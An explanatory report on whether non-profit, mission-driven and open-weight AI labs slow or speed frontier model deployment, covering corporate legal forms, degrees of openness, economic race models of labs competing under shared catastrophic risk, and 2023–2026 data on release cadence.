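# Whether Non-profit and Open AI Labs Change the Pace of Frontier Deployment

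## What are non-profit, mission-driven and open labs, and what does the pace of deployment mean?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at the time of their release. AI labs, the organisations that build AI models, differ in who owns them and how much of their work they give away. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity with the stated goal of advancing AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2024). Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is a mission-driven lab, meaning a company that sells products but says a public mission governs its decisions. Its founders left OpenAI to build a company that more clearly put safety first, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Meta, the owner of Facebook, is an ordinary business but has let anyone download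 some of its models.

Many people hoped that labs with a public purpose would deploy powerful AI more carefully than labs racing for profit. Whether they have done so depends on what their legal forms require and on what "faster" and "slower" deployment mean.

### Four legal forms

The American forms that matter here differ in who appoints the directors, who can take those directors to court and who receives the profit.

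| Form | Who appoints directors | Who may sue them | Who receives profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit | Usually the sitting board | Chiefly the state attorney general | Nobody; any surplus stays with the charity |
| Capped-profit company (OpenAI from 2019 to 2025) | The parent charity's board is in control | Chiefly the attorney general, through the charity | Investors and staff up to a ceiling, then the charity |
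| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders, unless the charter gives a special class of shares that power | Shareholders above a minimum holding | Shareholders |
| Ordinary company | Shareholders, with the same exception | Any shareholder | Shareholders |

Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies non-profit accountability at Tufts University, explains in an essay on OpenAI that a charity has no shareholders to vote out its directors, and that the directors may not pay themselves a share of its earnings. If the directors stray from the mission, it is usually up to the state attorney general to act in the United States. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI states that the attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. A member of the public who thinks a charity has released a model too early can write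 to that office, but usually cannot sue.

A charity can also control a business. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, so $10 million could return up to $1 billion, and the non-profit would own everything beyond that. Only a minority of the non-profit's directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors agreed in writing that the mission came first, even at the cost of their stake. The cap restrains the pursuit of profit less than it may seem to, because until investors reach it, an extra dollar of profit is worth as much to them as it would be in any other company.

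A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, which governs both OpenAI's company and Anthropic, directors must balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the stated public benefit. They must report to shareholders on that benefit at least every two years. Directors satisfy the duty to balance with any informed and disinterested decision, except one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They would therefore probably be safe in court whether they held a model back for six months at great cost or released it right away because the company needed the revenue.

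The people whom the public benefit is supposed to help cannot enforce it either, because the statute gives directors no duty to them. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balancing. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. OpenAI was unlisted in early 2026, when Ebrahim reported its valuation as $500 billion, so 2% came to $10 billion. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 lowered the minimum there to $2 million, which many investment funds could meet. An ordinary Delaware company has no such minimum for a shareholder who sues on its behalf, according to the law textbook on Open Casebook.

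The duty that an ordinary company's directors owe shareholders is clearest when someone offers to buy the company. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Gadinis said that even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a public benefit corporation would have had room to refuse. The difference is smaller in day-to-day matters, since courts seldom second-guess ordinary directors either, and a board that delays a risky product can nearly always say that it is protecting the company's long-term value.

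An organization's share of a company's profits can differ from its share of control. Since OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, its charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has owned about 26% of the company and appointed all of its directors. At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the board through a special class of shares. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes this arrangement, based on the company's October filing.

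### Degrees of openness

"Open" is an even looser word than "non-profit". In its oldest sense, it means that a lab publishes how it built a system so that other researchers can try to repeat the work. OpenAI did this in its early years. For a large model, the published method alone is useful to few people because training is so expensive. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) estimated the computing cost of a frontier model at $10 million to $100 million at the time and expected it to rise into the billions.

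Open weights remove that barrier. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts so that the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on suitable hardware and train it further for their own purposes, without paying for the original training. The developer may still keep the training data and code private and attach conditions. Meta called Llama 2 open source, but the licence barred commercial use by developers with more than 700 million monthly users and barred anyone from using the model's outputs to train other language models.

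Full open source requires more than releasing a model's weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI that also requires the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

The distinction that matters most for the speed of release is between closed models, which people can reach only through the developer's own products or programming interface, and models with open weights. The developer of a closed model can add safeguards after release or withdraw the model. Seger and colleagues stress that publishing weights cannot be undone. Users need not install a safer version, and they can remove protections. Deleting one line of code was enough to remove the safety filter from Stable Diffusion, an image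 generator. Open weights also make it hard to release a model in steps. Meta at first gave the weights of the original LLaMA only to researchers it approved case by case, but somebody leaked them onto the internet a week later.

### Openness and non-profit status are independent

People often run the two ideas together, perhaps because OpenAI's name and founding promises did. In fact all four combinations have existed.

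The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle is an open, non-profit lab. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded it in 2014, according to GeekWire. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 announced Olmicro, a set of small language models, and published their code, training logs and copies saved at many points during training. "We're not here to make profits", the announcement reads. The largest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion parameters, a size suited to studying how models learn rather than competing at the frontier.

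In 2023, OpenAI was non-profit and closed. A charity's board controlled it, and outsiders could use its GPT-4 model only through products and interfaces run by OpenAI or partners such as Microsoft. Meta that year was for-profit and open, at least in the sense that it released model weights. Google's DeepMind was for-profit and closed with Chinchilla, a language model that outsiders could not use at all. But DeepMind published a paper on how it trained Chinchilla, so calling a lab "closed" is unclear without saying what it withholds.

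Evidence about one property is therefore little help in judging the other. For example, a finding that open weights speed up the industry would not show that charities do the same, nor would a single delay by a charity's board show that openness slows deployment.

### Four measures of pace

Deployment means putting a model to use outside the team that built it, whether inside the company, with selected partners or with the public. At least four things could affect its pace, and some can speed it up while others slow it down.

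The pace of deployment can mean the date on which a capability first becomes available, but that date can differ between users. Seger and colleagues noted in 2023 that some of Microsoft's business customers had access to GPT-4's ability to interpret images before OpenAI had made it widely available.

Release cadence is how often a lab, or the whole industry, puts out new models. A higher cadence may only mean smaller steps, not a faster pace. If one lab releases a model every January and another releases one every quarter, and both are at the same level each January, the second lab has four times the cadence. Its users get some abilities months earlier but never face a whole year's improvement at once. People disagree about whether the second lab's approach is the faster or the gentler one.

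The testing window is the time evaluators have with a model before its release. A lab can lengthen it without delaying the release by giving evaluators access during training. The window can also shrink without a change in the release date if training overruns. A long window is some evidence of care, but we can't infer much from it about whether the lab would act on a bad result.

The last measure is how many people get access at once. General release opens a model to any customer or member of the public, while a staged release starts with small or vetted groups and widens access in steps. Two labs can reach the same capability on the same day, yet one can give access to a million times as many people as the other. OpenAI launched ChatGPT to the public in 2022, and two years later more than 300 million people used it each week.

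The pace of deployment is different from the speed of development, which is how quickly a lab improves its models. ABC News reported that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was doing some of the work. That speed could double again without any more public releases, although using new models inside the company would count as deployment.

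### Disruptive deployment

Fast deployment is a worry mainly because users, institutions and defenders need time to adapt. A deployment is disruptive in this sense when it is too broad and sudden for them to keep up. Users have to learn what a model gets wrong, schools have to rethink their exams, and software maintainers have to fix flaws before attackers using the same model find them.

The definition is relative, because a release that would have been disruptive in one year may be harmless two years later, once defences have improved. Seger and colleagues similarly write that a model too risky to open at first may become safe to open as "societal resilience" grows. A release must also be both broad and sudden to count as disruptive. Giving a powerful model to fifty security teams is sudden but narrow, while a gradual rollout to a billion people is broad but leaves time to adjust. A slow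 and careful release can still do harm without being disruptive in this sense. No single number measures disruption, so most of the available evidence concerns the four measures above and bears on disruption only indirectly.

### Two different questions about a lab's effect

A lab's legal form or openness may change the pace of its own releases, and the lab's existence may change the pace of everyone's. Arguments about OpenAI and Anthropic often confuse these two effects, though they can easily point in opposite directions.

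Suppose a lab holds a finished model back for six months. Its form may well have slowed its own releases, but if a rival releases an equally capable model after two months, the public has waited only two months. Now suppose the cautious lab had earlier shown investors that such models could make money, and had trained the people who went on to found the rival. The world might then have the capability years sooner than if the lab had never existed, however careful the lab was with its own products. OpenAI may be an example. Its 2024 history credits the company's progress, in part, for the "vibrant competition" in the field, and Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI. OpenAI was boasting and had an interest in making the claim, so the remark shows that an effect on rivals is plausible but not how large it was.

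Both questions are about what would have happened without a given lab or decision. For a lab's own releases, the comparison is with the same lab under another legal form. This comparison is difficult because cautious founders may choose a cautious form and might have behaved the same way without it. For the whole industry, the comparison is with a history without the lab, which involves much more guesswork because somebody else might have built the same thing a year later, or nobody might have tried for ten years.

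### Timeline, 2015 to November 2026

The October 2025 date comes from the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

- **2015:** OpenAI begins as a non-profit research lab.
- **March 2019:** OpenAI sets up its capped-profit company under the non-profit's control.
- **2020:** OpenAI builds its first commercial product.
- **2021:** Seven former OpenAI employees found Anthropic.
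- **November 2022:** OpenAI launches ChatGPT to the public.
- **July 2023:** Meta publishes the weights of Llama 2.
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's non-profit board dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days.
- **December 2024:** OpenAI announces a plan to turn its company into a public benefit corporation.
- **October 2025:** The restructuring goes ahead after the attorneys general of Delaware and California complete their reviews.
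- **September 2026:** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for an industry-wide slowdown after a researcher resigns over safety.
- **November 2026:** Anthropic lists on the stock market and ends its first day worth $1.75 trillion.

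## Why would commercial incentives speed up deployment?

A company loses money while it waits to release a finished AI model, and it bears only part of the harm if it releases the model too soon. Economists have recently built formal models of AI races around those two facts. These economic models can distinguish between the gains from speed that a lab takes from its rivals and the gains that would remain if every lab slowed down together. They also show which of a lab's motives would have to change before it would slow down alone, but they do not measure what labs have done.

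### What a lab loses by waiting

In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to delay the general release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly over cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI at first offered them only to a small group of partners, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher, criticized the situation, arguing that labs recover a significant fraction of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and margins shrink. "Every week of delay is eating into the narrow window," Ball wrote (quoted in Willison, 2026). The newsletter *6/25* describes Ball as OpenAI's head of Strategic Futures, so Ball had an interest in the matter.

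The argument is plausible, but its strength depends on what rivals do. Suppose a model earns most of its profit in the 20 weeks before a rival matches it. If the rival keeps to its own schedule, a four-week delay costs the first lab a fifth of that profit. If a common rule also delays the rival by four weeks, the first lab still gets its 20 weeks and loses only what it costs to be paid later. The revenue window therefore gives a lab a strong reason not to delay alone, but a much weaker reason to oppose a delay that applies to every lab.

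Fundraising probably adds to the pressure to deploy, though the evidence is thinner. Investors cannot easily judge unreleased research, so they may judge a lab by what it releases. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, note that the valuations of leading private labs have risen along with the capabilities of their models, historically doubling about every six months. That is consistent with visible progress attracting investment, but it doesn't show whether investors were paying for releases or for the research behind them.

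Investors may also be paying for a windfall they expect well in the future. *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, a sceptical essay, reports that the stock market filing of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, put the company's potential market at $28.5 trillion. The world market for IT and software is $5–6 trillion. The essay argues that the first lab to build human-level AI will not receive such a windfall. Even if that is right, a lab whose investors expect one has good reason not to look slow.

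Ball's second argument is about how widely labs release their models. Ball wrote that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve whichever hundred companies the government approves. A lab that has paid for capacity in advance needs many customers as well as early ones, so it has a reason to avoid staged release even when staging wouldn't delay the first date of access.

Arriving first may also win customers for good, for several reasons that Choi and colleagues list. Users' prompts and corrections help a lab improve its model, which attracts more users. People who have taught an AI agent their habits are reluctant to switch. A lab with a better model can also use it to write the code for the next one. That last advantage encourages fast development but not necessarily fast release, because a lab gets it by using the model internally. The advantage from user data may also be smaller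 than it sounds. Choi and colleagues cite Hagiu and Wright, who argue that it weakens when rivals can get similar data or when more data stops helping.

Finally, a company does not pay for all the harm it causes. If a faulty model does $10 billion of damage and the company has to pay $1 billion, a company deciding when to release on purely commercial grounds would ignore the other $9 billion. This would also be true of a monopolist, but competition strengthens the incentive to release early because a company that waits loses business to its rivals.

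### Gan's model of a race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that face a prize for arriving early and a danger they all share. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable, and a larger share leads to earlier arrival.

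This is a model of how fast labs develop AI, so it applies to deployment only if labs release what they build. It also leaves out the revenue labs earn along the way, so it doesn't account for Ball's window.

The labs compete for commercial leadership. One of the N labs wins a prize worth Π, and each lab also keeps a business worth B whether or not it wins. Arriving early improves a lab's odds without guaranteeing a win. Each month's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ (kappa) is a parameter. With Gan's value of 0.075 for κ, a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. The prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, Π/(Π + NB), is written as π, which here is not the mathematical constant.

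The shared hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's prize and business. Monthly hazards add up, so 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and about an 11% probability of catastrophe. Delay can reduce the cumulative hazard by giving safety research more time to build up before AI becomes more powerful. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay.

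Now suppose the labs are level and one of them considers arriving a month earlier.

1. **The cost.** The industry's cumulative hazard rises by V/N, because the lab's own system accounts for one Nth of the danger.
2. **The gain from getting paid sooner.** This is r, the monthly discount rate.
3. **The gain from better odds.** The lab's chance of winning rises by κ(N−1)/N². As a fraction of all the lab expects to receive, that is worth κ(N−1)π/N.
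4. **The stopping point.** The lab keeps speeding up until V/N = r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives V = Nr + κ(N−1)π.

The right-hand side is the lab's hurdle, the cut in cumulative hazard that would persuade it to accept another month's delay. Gan assumes three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a prize that makes up half the industry's value. A month's lead then raises a lab's chance of winning from 33.3% to about 35%, which is worth 2.5% of its expected payoff. Adding the 0.25% for earlier payment gives 2.75%, and multiplying by three gives a hurdle of about 8.3%.

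Impatience, measured by the discount rate, contributes 0.25 percentage points to the hurdle. The lab's neglect of two thirds of the danger adds 0.50 and the contest adds 7.5, for a total of 8.25%. Under a common rule that sets one research share for everyone, the contest drops out because some lab will win the prize at any speed, and the labs together count all the hazard, so their hurdle is only the discount rate of 0.25%. A racing lab would therefore turn down a month's delay that cut the cumulative hazard by 0.08, while labs under a common rule would accept one that cut it by 0.003.

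Gan's calculations turn these hurdles into speeds:

| Case | Share of computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize awarded regardless of speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
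| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These inputs are hypothetical. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the 50% research share, then chose κ so that racing labs would pick it. The model therefore shows how strong commercial rivalry would have to be to make labs spend half their computing power on research, given the scenario's other assumptions. It does not show that rivalry actually has this effect.

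The 69-month figure is also somewhat doubtful, because it depends on computing power doubling every six months even though labs under the common rule almost stop research. By the end they have nearly 3,000 times as much computing power as they started with, so even a tiny share of it supports a lot of research. Real investors would presumably buy fewer chips for labs that had almost stopped improving their models.

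If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, which is still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. The contest also matters less. If Gan removes it first, 69% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule goes away, but if Gan first removes the labs' neglect of shared danger, the contest accounts for only 20%. In the 75% scenario, the two figures are 91% and 39%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other, so quoting only the larger figure would be misleading. If the chance of catastrophe from racing is below about 11.8%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed research share. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5–10%, although those estimates are not specifically about a full-speed takeoff.

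### Racing without a profit motive

Models of this kind go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

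The model represents rivalry between teams as "enmity", e, which measures how much a team minds another team's success, and it has no variable for money. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and μ is the importance of skill. When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2 and five teams each choose 1/5, so going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. With no enmity, every team chooses full safety.

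Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about one another can make teams less safe. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows both teams' skill, because a team with a close rival cuts more corners.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) object in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that this framework does not account for the incentives behind players' investment. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper mainly from the University of Chicago, partly addresses those incentives. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety while competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. The more firms there are sharing the industry's resources, the more of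 those resources go to speed.

They also identify a critical market size above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe even if it dropped out, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument and uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which it holds.

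In the Chicago model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. In a market with few firms, each may spend enough of the extra resources on safety to reduce the risk.

This would explain why company leaders warn about AI while spending billions on it. Another possible explanation is that they have misjudged their own interests. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that people can race even when racing is not in their selfish interest, and compares them to cities each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through its own gates. If rivals are mistaken about what AI will bring them, a cautious lab might slow them down by argument alone, which will not work if they are responding correctly to their incentives.

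### Why competitors sometimes wait

Competition can also delay a release, because a firm can wait and learn for free from a rival's product. In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms can each release a product now or test it privately and release it later. A safe product earns a profit, but a firm that releases an unsafe one pays damages and then withdraws it. The first firm to release keeps more than half of the market if the other follows.

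Some invented numbers illustrate their formulas. Suppose the whole market is worth 1 per period, an unsafe product costs its maker 1, and the two products are so alike that either both are safe or neither is.

In the first case, each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, private tests always find the problem, and the first firm to release keeps 90% of the market. If both firms wait, each can expect to earn 0.225. If only one releases early, it can expect 0.305 and its rival 0.045. Each firm therefore releases early whatever the other does, and each can expect only 0.175. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. If the first firm to release keeps only 60% of the market, both wait. At 65%, each releases early only if it expects the other to, which they describe as fear of missing out.

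Now suppose the chance of an unsafe product is 60%, tests catch only three quarters of unsafe products, and the first mover keeps 55% of the market. A firm that releases alone earns 0.02, while the rival that waits and learns from the release earns 0.18. Neither wants to go first, so both wait and earn about 0.07 each, although they would earn 0.10 each by releasing together.

This kind of waiting is "insufficient entry" from the firms' point of view, but it may be better for everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that when a disaster would do great harm to the public and the two periods matter about equally, society does best if neither firm releases early. Their result also means that a lab that releases second may just be letting a rival find the problems, rather than being more careful.

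The model assumes that a firm can stop the harm from a dangerous product by withdrawing it. This is reasonable for many problems with closed models but not for open weights, which nobody can recall. It also assumes that one period of use reveals whether a product is safe. Users may quickly discover that a rival's chatbot gives bad medical advice, but a year without incident would not prove that its successor could never escape human control.

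### If one lab slows down

The models make different assumptions about what labs want, so they disagree about what a change of motive would do.

| Model | What a lab wants | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A working AI, preferably its own | Level of precautions |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | To build AGI first and avoid catastrophe | Split between speed and safety |
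| Gan | The prize and its own business, provided no catastrophe happens | Share of computing power for research |
| Choi and colleagues | Profit after paying for damages | Release now or later |

In Gan's model, placing no value on the prize greatly changes a lab's own behaviour. The lab no longer takes the contest into account, so its hurdle falls from 8.3% to 0.75% a month. It would then spend about 0.33% of its computing power on research, whatever its rivals did.

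The effect on the industry is much smaller. Gan calculates what happens when one of three labs limits research to 0.06% of its computing power, the still lower share that the common rule would set. The other two cut their research shares only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Most of this fall comes from the restrained lab's own system being less dangerous. Even if the rivals had not reacted, Gan's formula would put the probability at about 61%. Milder restraint by one lab achieves only a slightly larger share of the reduction that would follow if all three adopted it. If one lab limits research to 10% of its computing power, the probability falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do so.

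One lab's restraint may not slow its rivals at all. When the labs are nearly level, rivals respond by slowing down if the prize is large compared with a lab's other business, and by speeding up if it is small. Gan's three labs happen to be on the boundary between these two cases, so a little restraint by one has no effect on the others.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, when a firm credibly commits to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. A cautious government-backed project could have a similar effect. By the same reasoning, a cautious new lab might do some good, but only if rivals believe it will stay cautious; otherwise it just adds to the competition.

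How much commercial incentives speed up deployment depends heavily on whether labs can observe and respond to each other. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one speed for the whole period, so labs cannot agree to stay slow only while the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets labs adjust their speed over time, and finds that mutual restraint becomes easier to sustain as the danger grows and as labs become more patient. When risk is low and labs care little about the future, they race forever. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that labs facing high risk relative to profits would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. If they cannot see clearly what the others are doing, each waits for the others to stop first.

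*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper that models release dates directly, also finds that voluntary delays can last if everyone can see the commitments and detect a breach. More surprisingly, Qi warns that if a compulsory delay requires companies to submit a finished model and then wait, they may submit it earlier to keep their place in the queue. The public would then get a less developed model on the same date as before. This assumes that a company stops improving a model once it has submitted it.

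Even without a profit motive, the people running a charity might want to win because they think their rivals are reckless, which looks a lot like enmity in the terms of Armstrong and colleagues. A team with no enmity can also have a reason to hurry. In the two-team race, if the rival keeps its safety level at 0.5, a team that cared only about avoiding disaster would set its own level at about 0.83 rather than 1, because taking a few risks gives it a better chance of beating a more dangerous competitor. This reduces the overall chance of disaster only slightly, to about 43%, compared with 44% if the team takes every precaution.

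Making the prize smaller for every lab has a far larger effect than making one lab indifferent to it. When Gan cuts the prize from three times the value of a lab's other business to the same value, holding κ fixed, all three labs reduce research from 50% of computing power to about 8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 49%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies a race model to a proposal of this kind, in which AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. Such a promise changes the race only if the companies are racing for those profits.

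### When caution pays

Commercial incentives can also favour caution, most clearly when companies are liable for harm. Choi and colleagues calculate the damages that would make a single company choose the same release date as society would. Making the company pay for all the harm would delay release too long, because the company receives only part of the benefit. If customers gain $2 from a safe product for every $1 the company earns, the company should pay for a third of the harm an unsafe one causes.

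When two firms compete, setting damages at the right level is no longer enough, because each firm still gains by taking customers from the other. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the danger is existential. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and nobody could collect after the worst disasters.

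Concern for reputation and demand from business customers should also encourage some kinds of care. A bank will not want a model that leaks its clients' data, and a supplier whose model did so would find it harder to win the next contract. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition should encourage considerable spending on preventing many types of accident, since safety is often hard to separate from quality. But it also argues that companies neglect research on rare catastrophes, and cites as evidence a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers notice when a model regularly makes things up, but they cannot tell whether its developer spent too little on preventing a disaster that has never happened.

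A good safety record can even be a reason to release early. Choi and colleagues point out that the first mover's larger market share may partly be a premium for a product that has already proved safe. A company can earn that premium only by releasing its product before its rivals do.

### Are frequent small releases safer?

OpenAI responds to worries about haste by arguing that frequent small releases, which it calls iterative deployment, are safer than rare large ones. In its view, the lab can find problems while its models are still fairly weak, and the public has time to get used to each improvement. This approach also suits a company that wants revenue early, though the safety argument may still be correct.

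Choi and colleagues' model offers some support for this argument. If the present and the future matter equally and private tests catch fewer than half of unsafe products, a single company gains nothing by holding a product back for testing. It should release at once or not at all. The same is true for society, though the level of risk that separates the two choices may differ. Choi and colleagues also cite Acemoglu and Lensman, who find that society should adopt a risky technology gradually when it can learn about the risks over time, and Gans, who finds that the case for waiting depends on how people learn about harms and whether they can reverse them. So real use is sometimes the best available test, but only when the harm is limited and the developer can undo the release.

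Iterative deployment may not prevent disruption, meaning releases too broad and sudden for people to keep up with. Frequent releases spread a year's progress over the year, but the sales and user data from them may help the lab make the same progress in six months. People would then have half as long to adapt to the total change, even though each release is small.

Releasing improvements in small steps does not limit how many people each one reaches. A modest technical improvement can be disruptive if it reaches millions of people at once, as can happen when a lab releases every improvement to the general public. Staged release does address this problem. A small improvement can also have a large effect. If a model is just short of being able to find serious flaws in widely used software, the next minor version may be able to find them.

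The time between releases matters at least as much as the size of each release. If software maintainers need three months to fix the flaws that a new model exposes, a lab releasing monthly will have put out three more models before they finish. It will also have trained some of those models before learning what went wrong with the first. Iterative deployment is safer than a single large release only if the lab leaves enough time between releases to find problems and act on them. A lab that fears missing its chance to earn revenue has a reason to shorten that time.

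## How fast is frontier AI released now, and is commerce the cause?

Labs release models much more often than they did in 2023, though estimates of the change vary widely. The investment firm ARK estimates that the median gap between releases at five US labs fell from 37.5 days in 2023 to 11 days in early 2026. ARK used data from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The company's *AI Trends* plots models' scores against their release dates but doesn't list the gaps, so ARK calculated the medians itself, and they depend on which models it included.

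A chart that spread on X in September 2026, covering only OpenAI and Anthropic, shows a new model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. According to 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), a Chinese technology article, Anthropic released eight flagship models and OpenAI six from the start of 2026 to 22 September, a combined rate of one every 19 days. Ten Chinese developers released at least 28 more.

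Some labs now release frontier models faster, but others do not. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) covers five labs and counts new flagships and major versions but not minor updates. In the year to June 2026, Anthropic released six such models, about three times its earlier annual rate, and OpenAI released five, more than double its earlier rate. Google's rate stayed flat until a burst in spring 2026, and DeepSeek's held steady. The plot shows no frontier release from Meta after Llama 4 in April 2025, but it predates Muse Spark 1.1 and Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta released in July and September 2026.

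The major labs' combined release rate may have stopped rising for a while. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, Tunguz (2026) used the Artificial Analysis catalogue to count about 20 models a month from November 2025 to August 2026, with a flat trend. This is compatible with ARK's figures, because the count starts in November 2025 and can't show how much the rate had risen since 2023.

### Why the counts disagree

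The largest differences between release counts come from what people count as a release. SwiftAlerts counts five OpenAI models released in a year, while LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker* counts 32 in 180 days, about thirteen times the rate. The two counts cover different periods, but the tracker's rate is higher mainly because it includes minor variants of models, such as GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal.

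Counting small models can also make a developer seem to be speeding up while its frontier model is delayed. Google released four of its small, cheap Gemini Flash models in 106 days in 2026 (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). But its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, which chief executive Sundar Pichai had promised for June, had still not appeared in early September. Google had reportedly discarded internal candidates because they improved too little on Flash.

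The industry's gap between releases also shrinks when more labs join, even if no lab speeds up. If five labs each release a model every 100 days and their releases are evenly staggered, a new model appears every 20 days, and with ten labs, one appears every ten days. According to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), the number of labs with a model above 50 on the company's capability index rose from two to six between early June and mid-July 2026. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4*, a machine-made tally of ten labs, found 21 releases in 2023 and 84 in 2025, but part of that rise may come from labs that were just starting in 2023.

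ARK's list of five labs avoids most of this problem, but the sample is small. A gap of 37.5 days implies only about ten releases in 2023. Releases also come in clusters, which lower the median gap. If five models come out with gaps of two, three, three and 40 days, the median gap is three days and the average is 12. Four labs launched frontier models within eight days in July 2026, and Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models in the first week of September. Between those two clusters, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described the frontier as "sort of paused", while a White House plan to vet new models was pending.

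### Are the steps getting smaller?

Some of the extra releases are smaller improvements. Tunguz found that gains of three points or more on the Artificial Analysis index came about 3.5 months apart. At 20 models a month, the labs released roughly 70 models for each gain of that size.

But progress has sped up too, at least in some fields. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested which best predicted later results that were left out of the fitting. Progress accelerated on three of the measures: a general index, a mathematics index, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models was two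 to three times as steep. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

Epoch AI also had to check that more frequent releases were not causing the acceleration it measured. Suppose a lab's best internal model improves by one point a month. Its public model is on average six months behind if the lab releases once a year, but only about two weeks behind if it releases monthly. As the lab moves from yearly to monthly releases, its public models gain an extra five or six points, even though research has not sped up. One version of Epoch AI's test removes this effect by drawing a straight line from each record to the next, and it still shows the acceleration.

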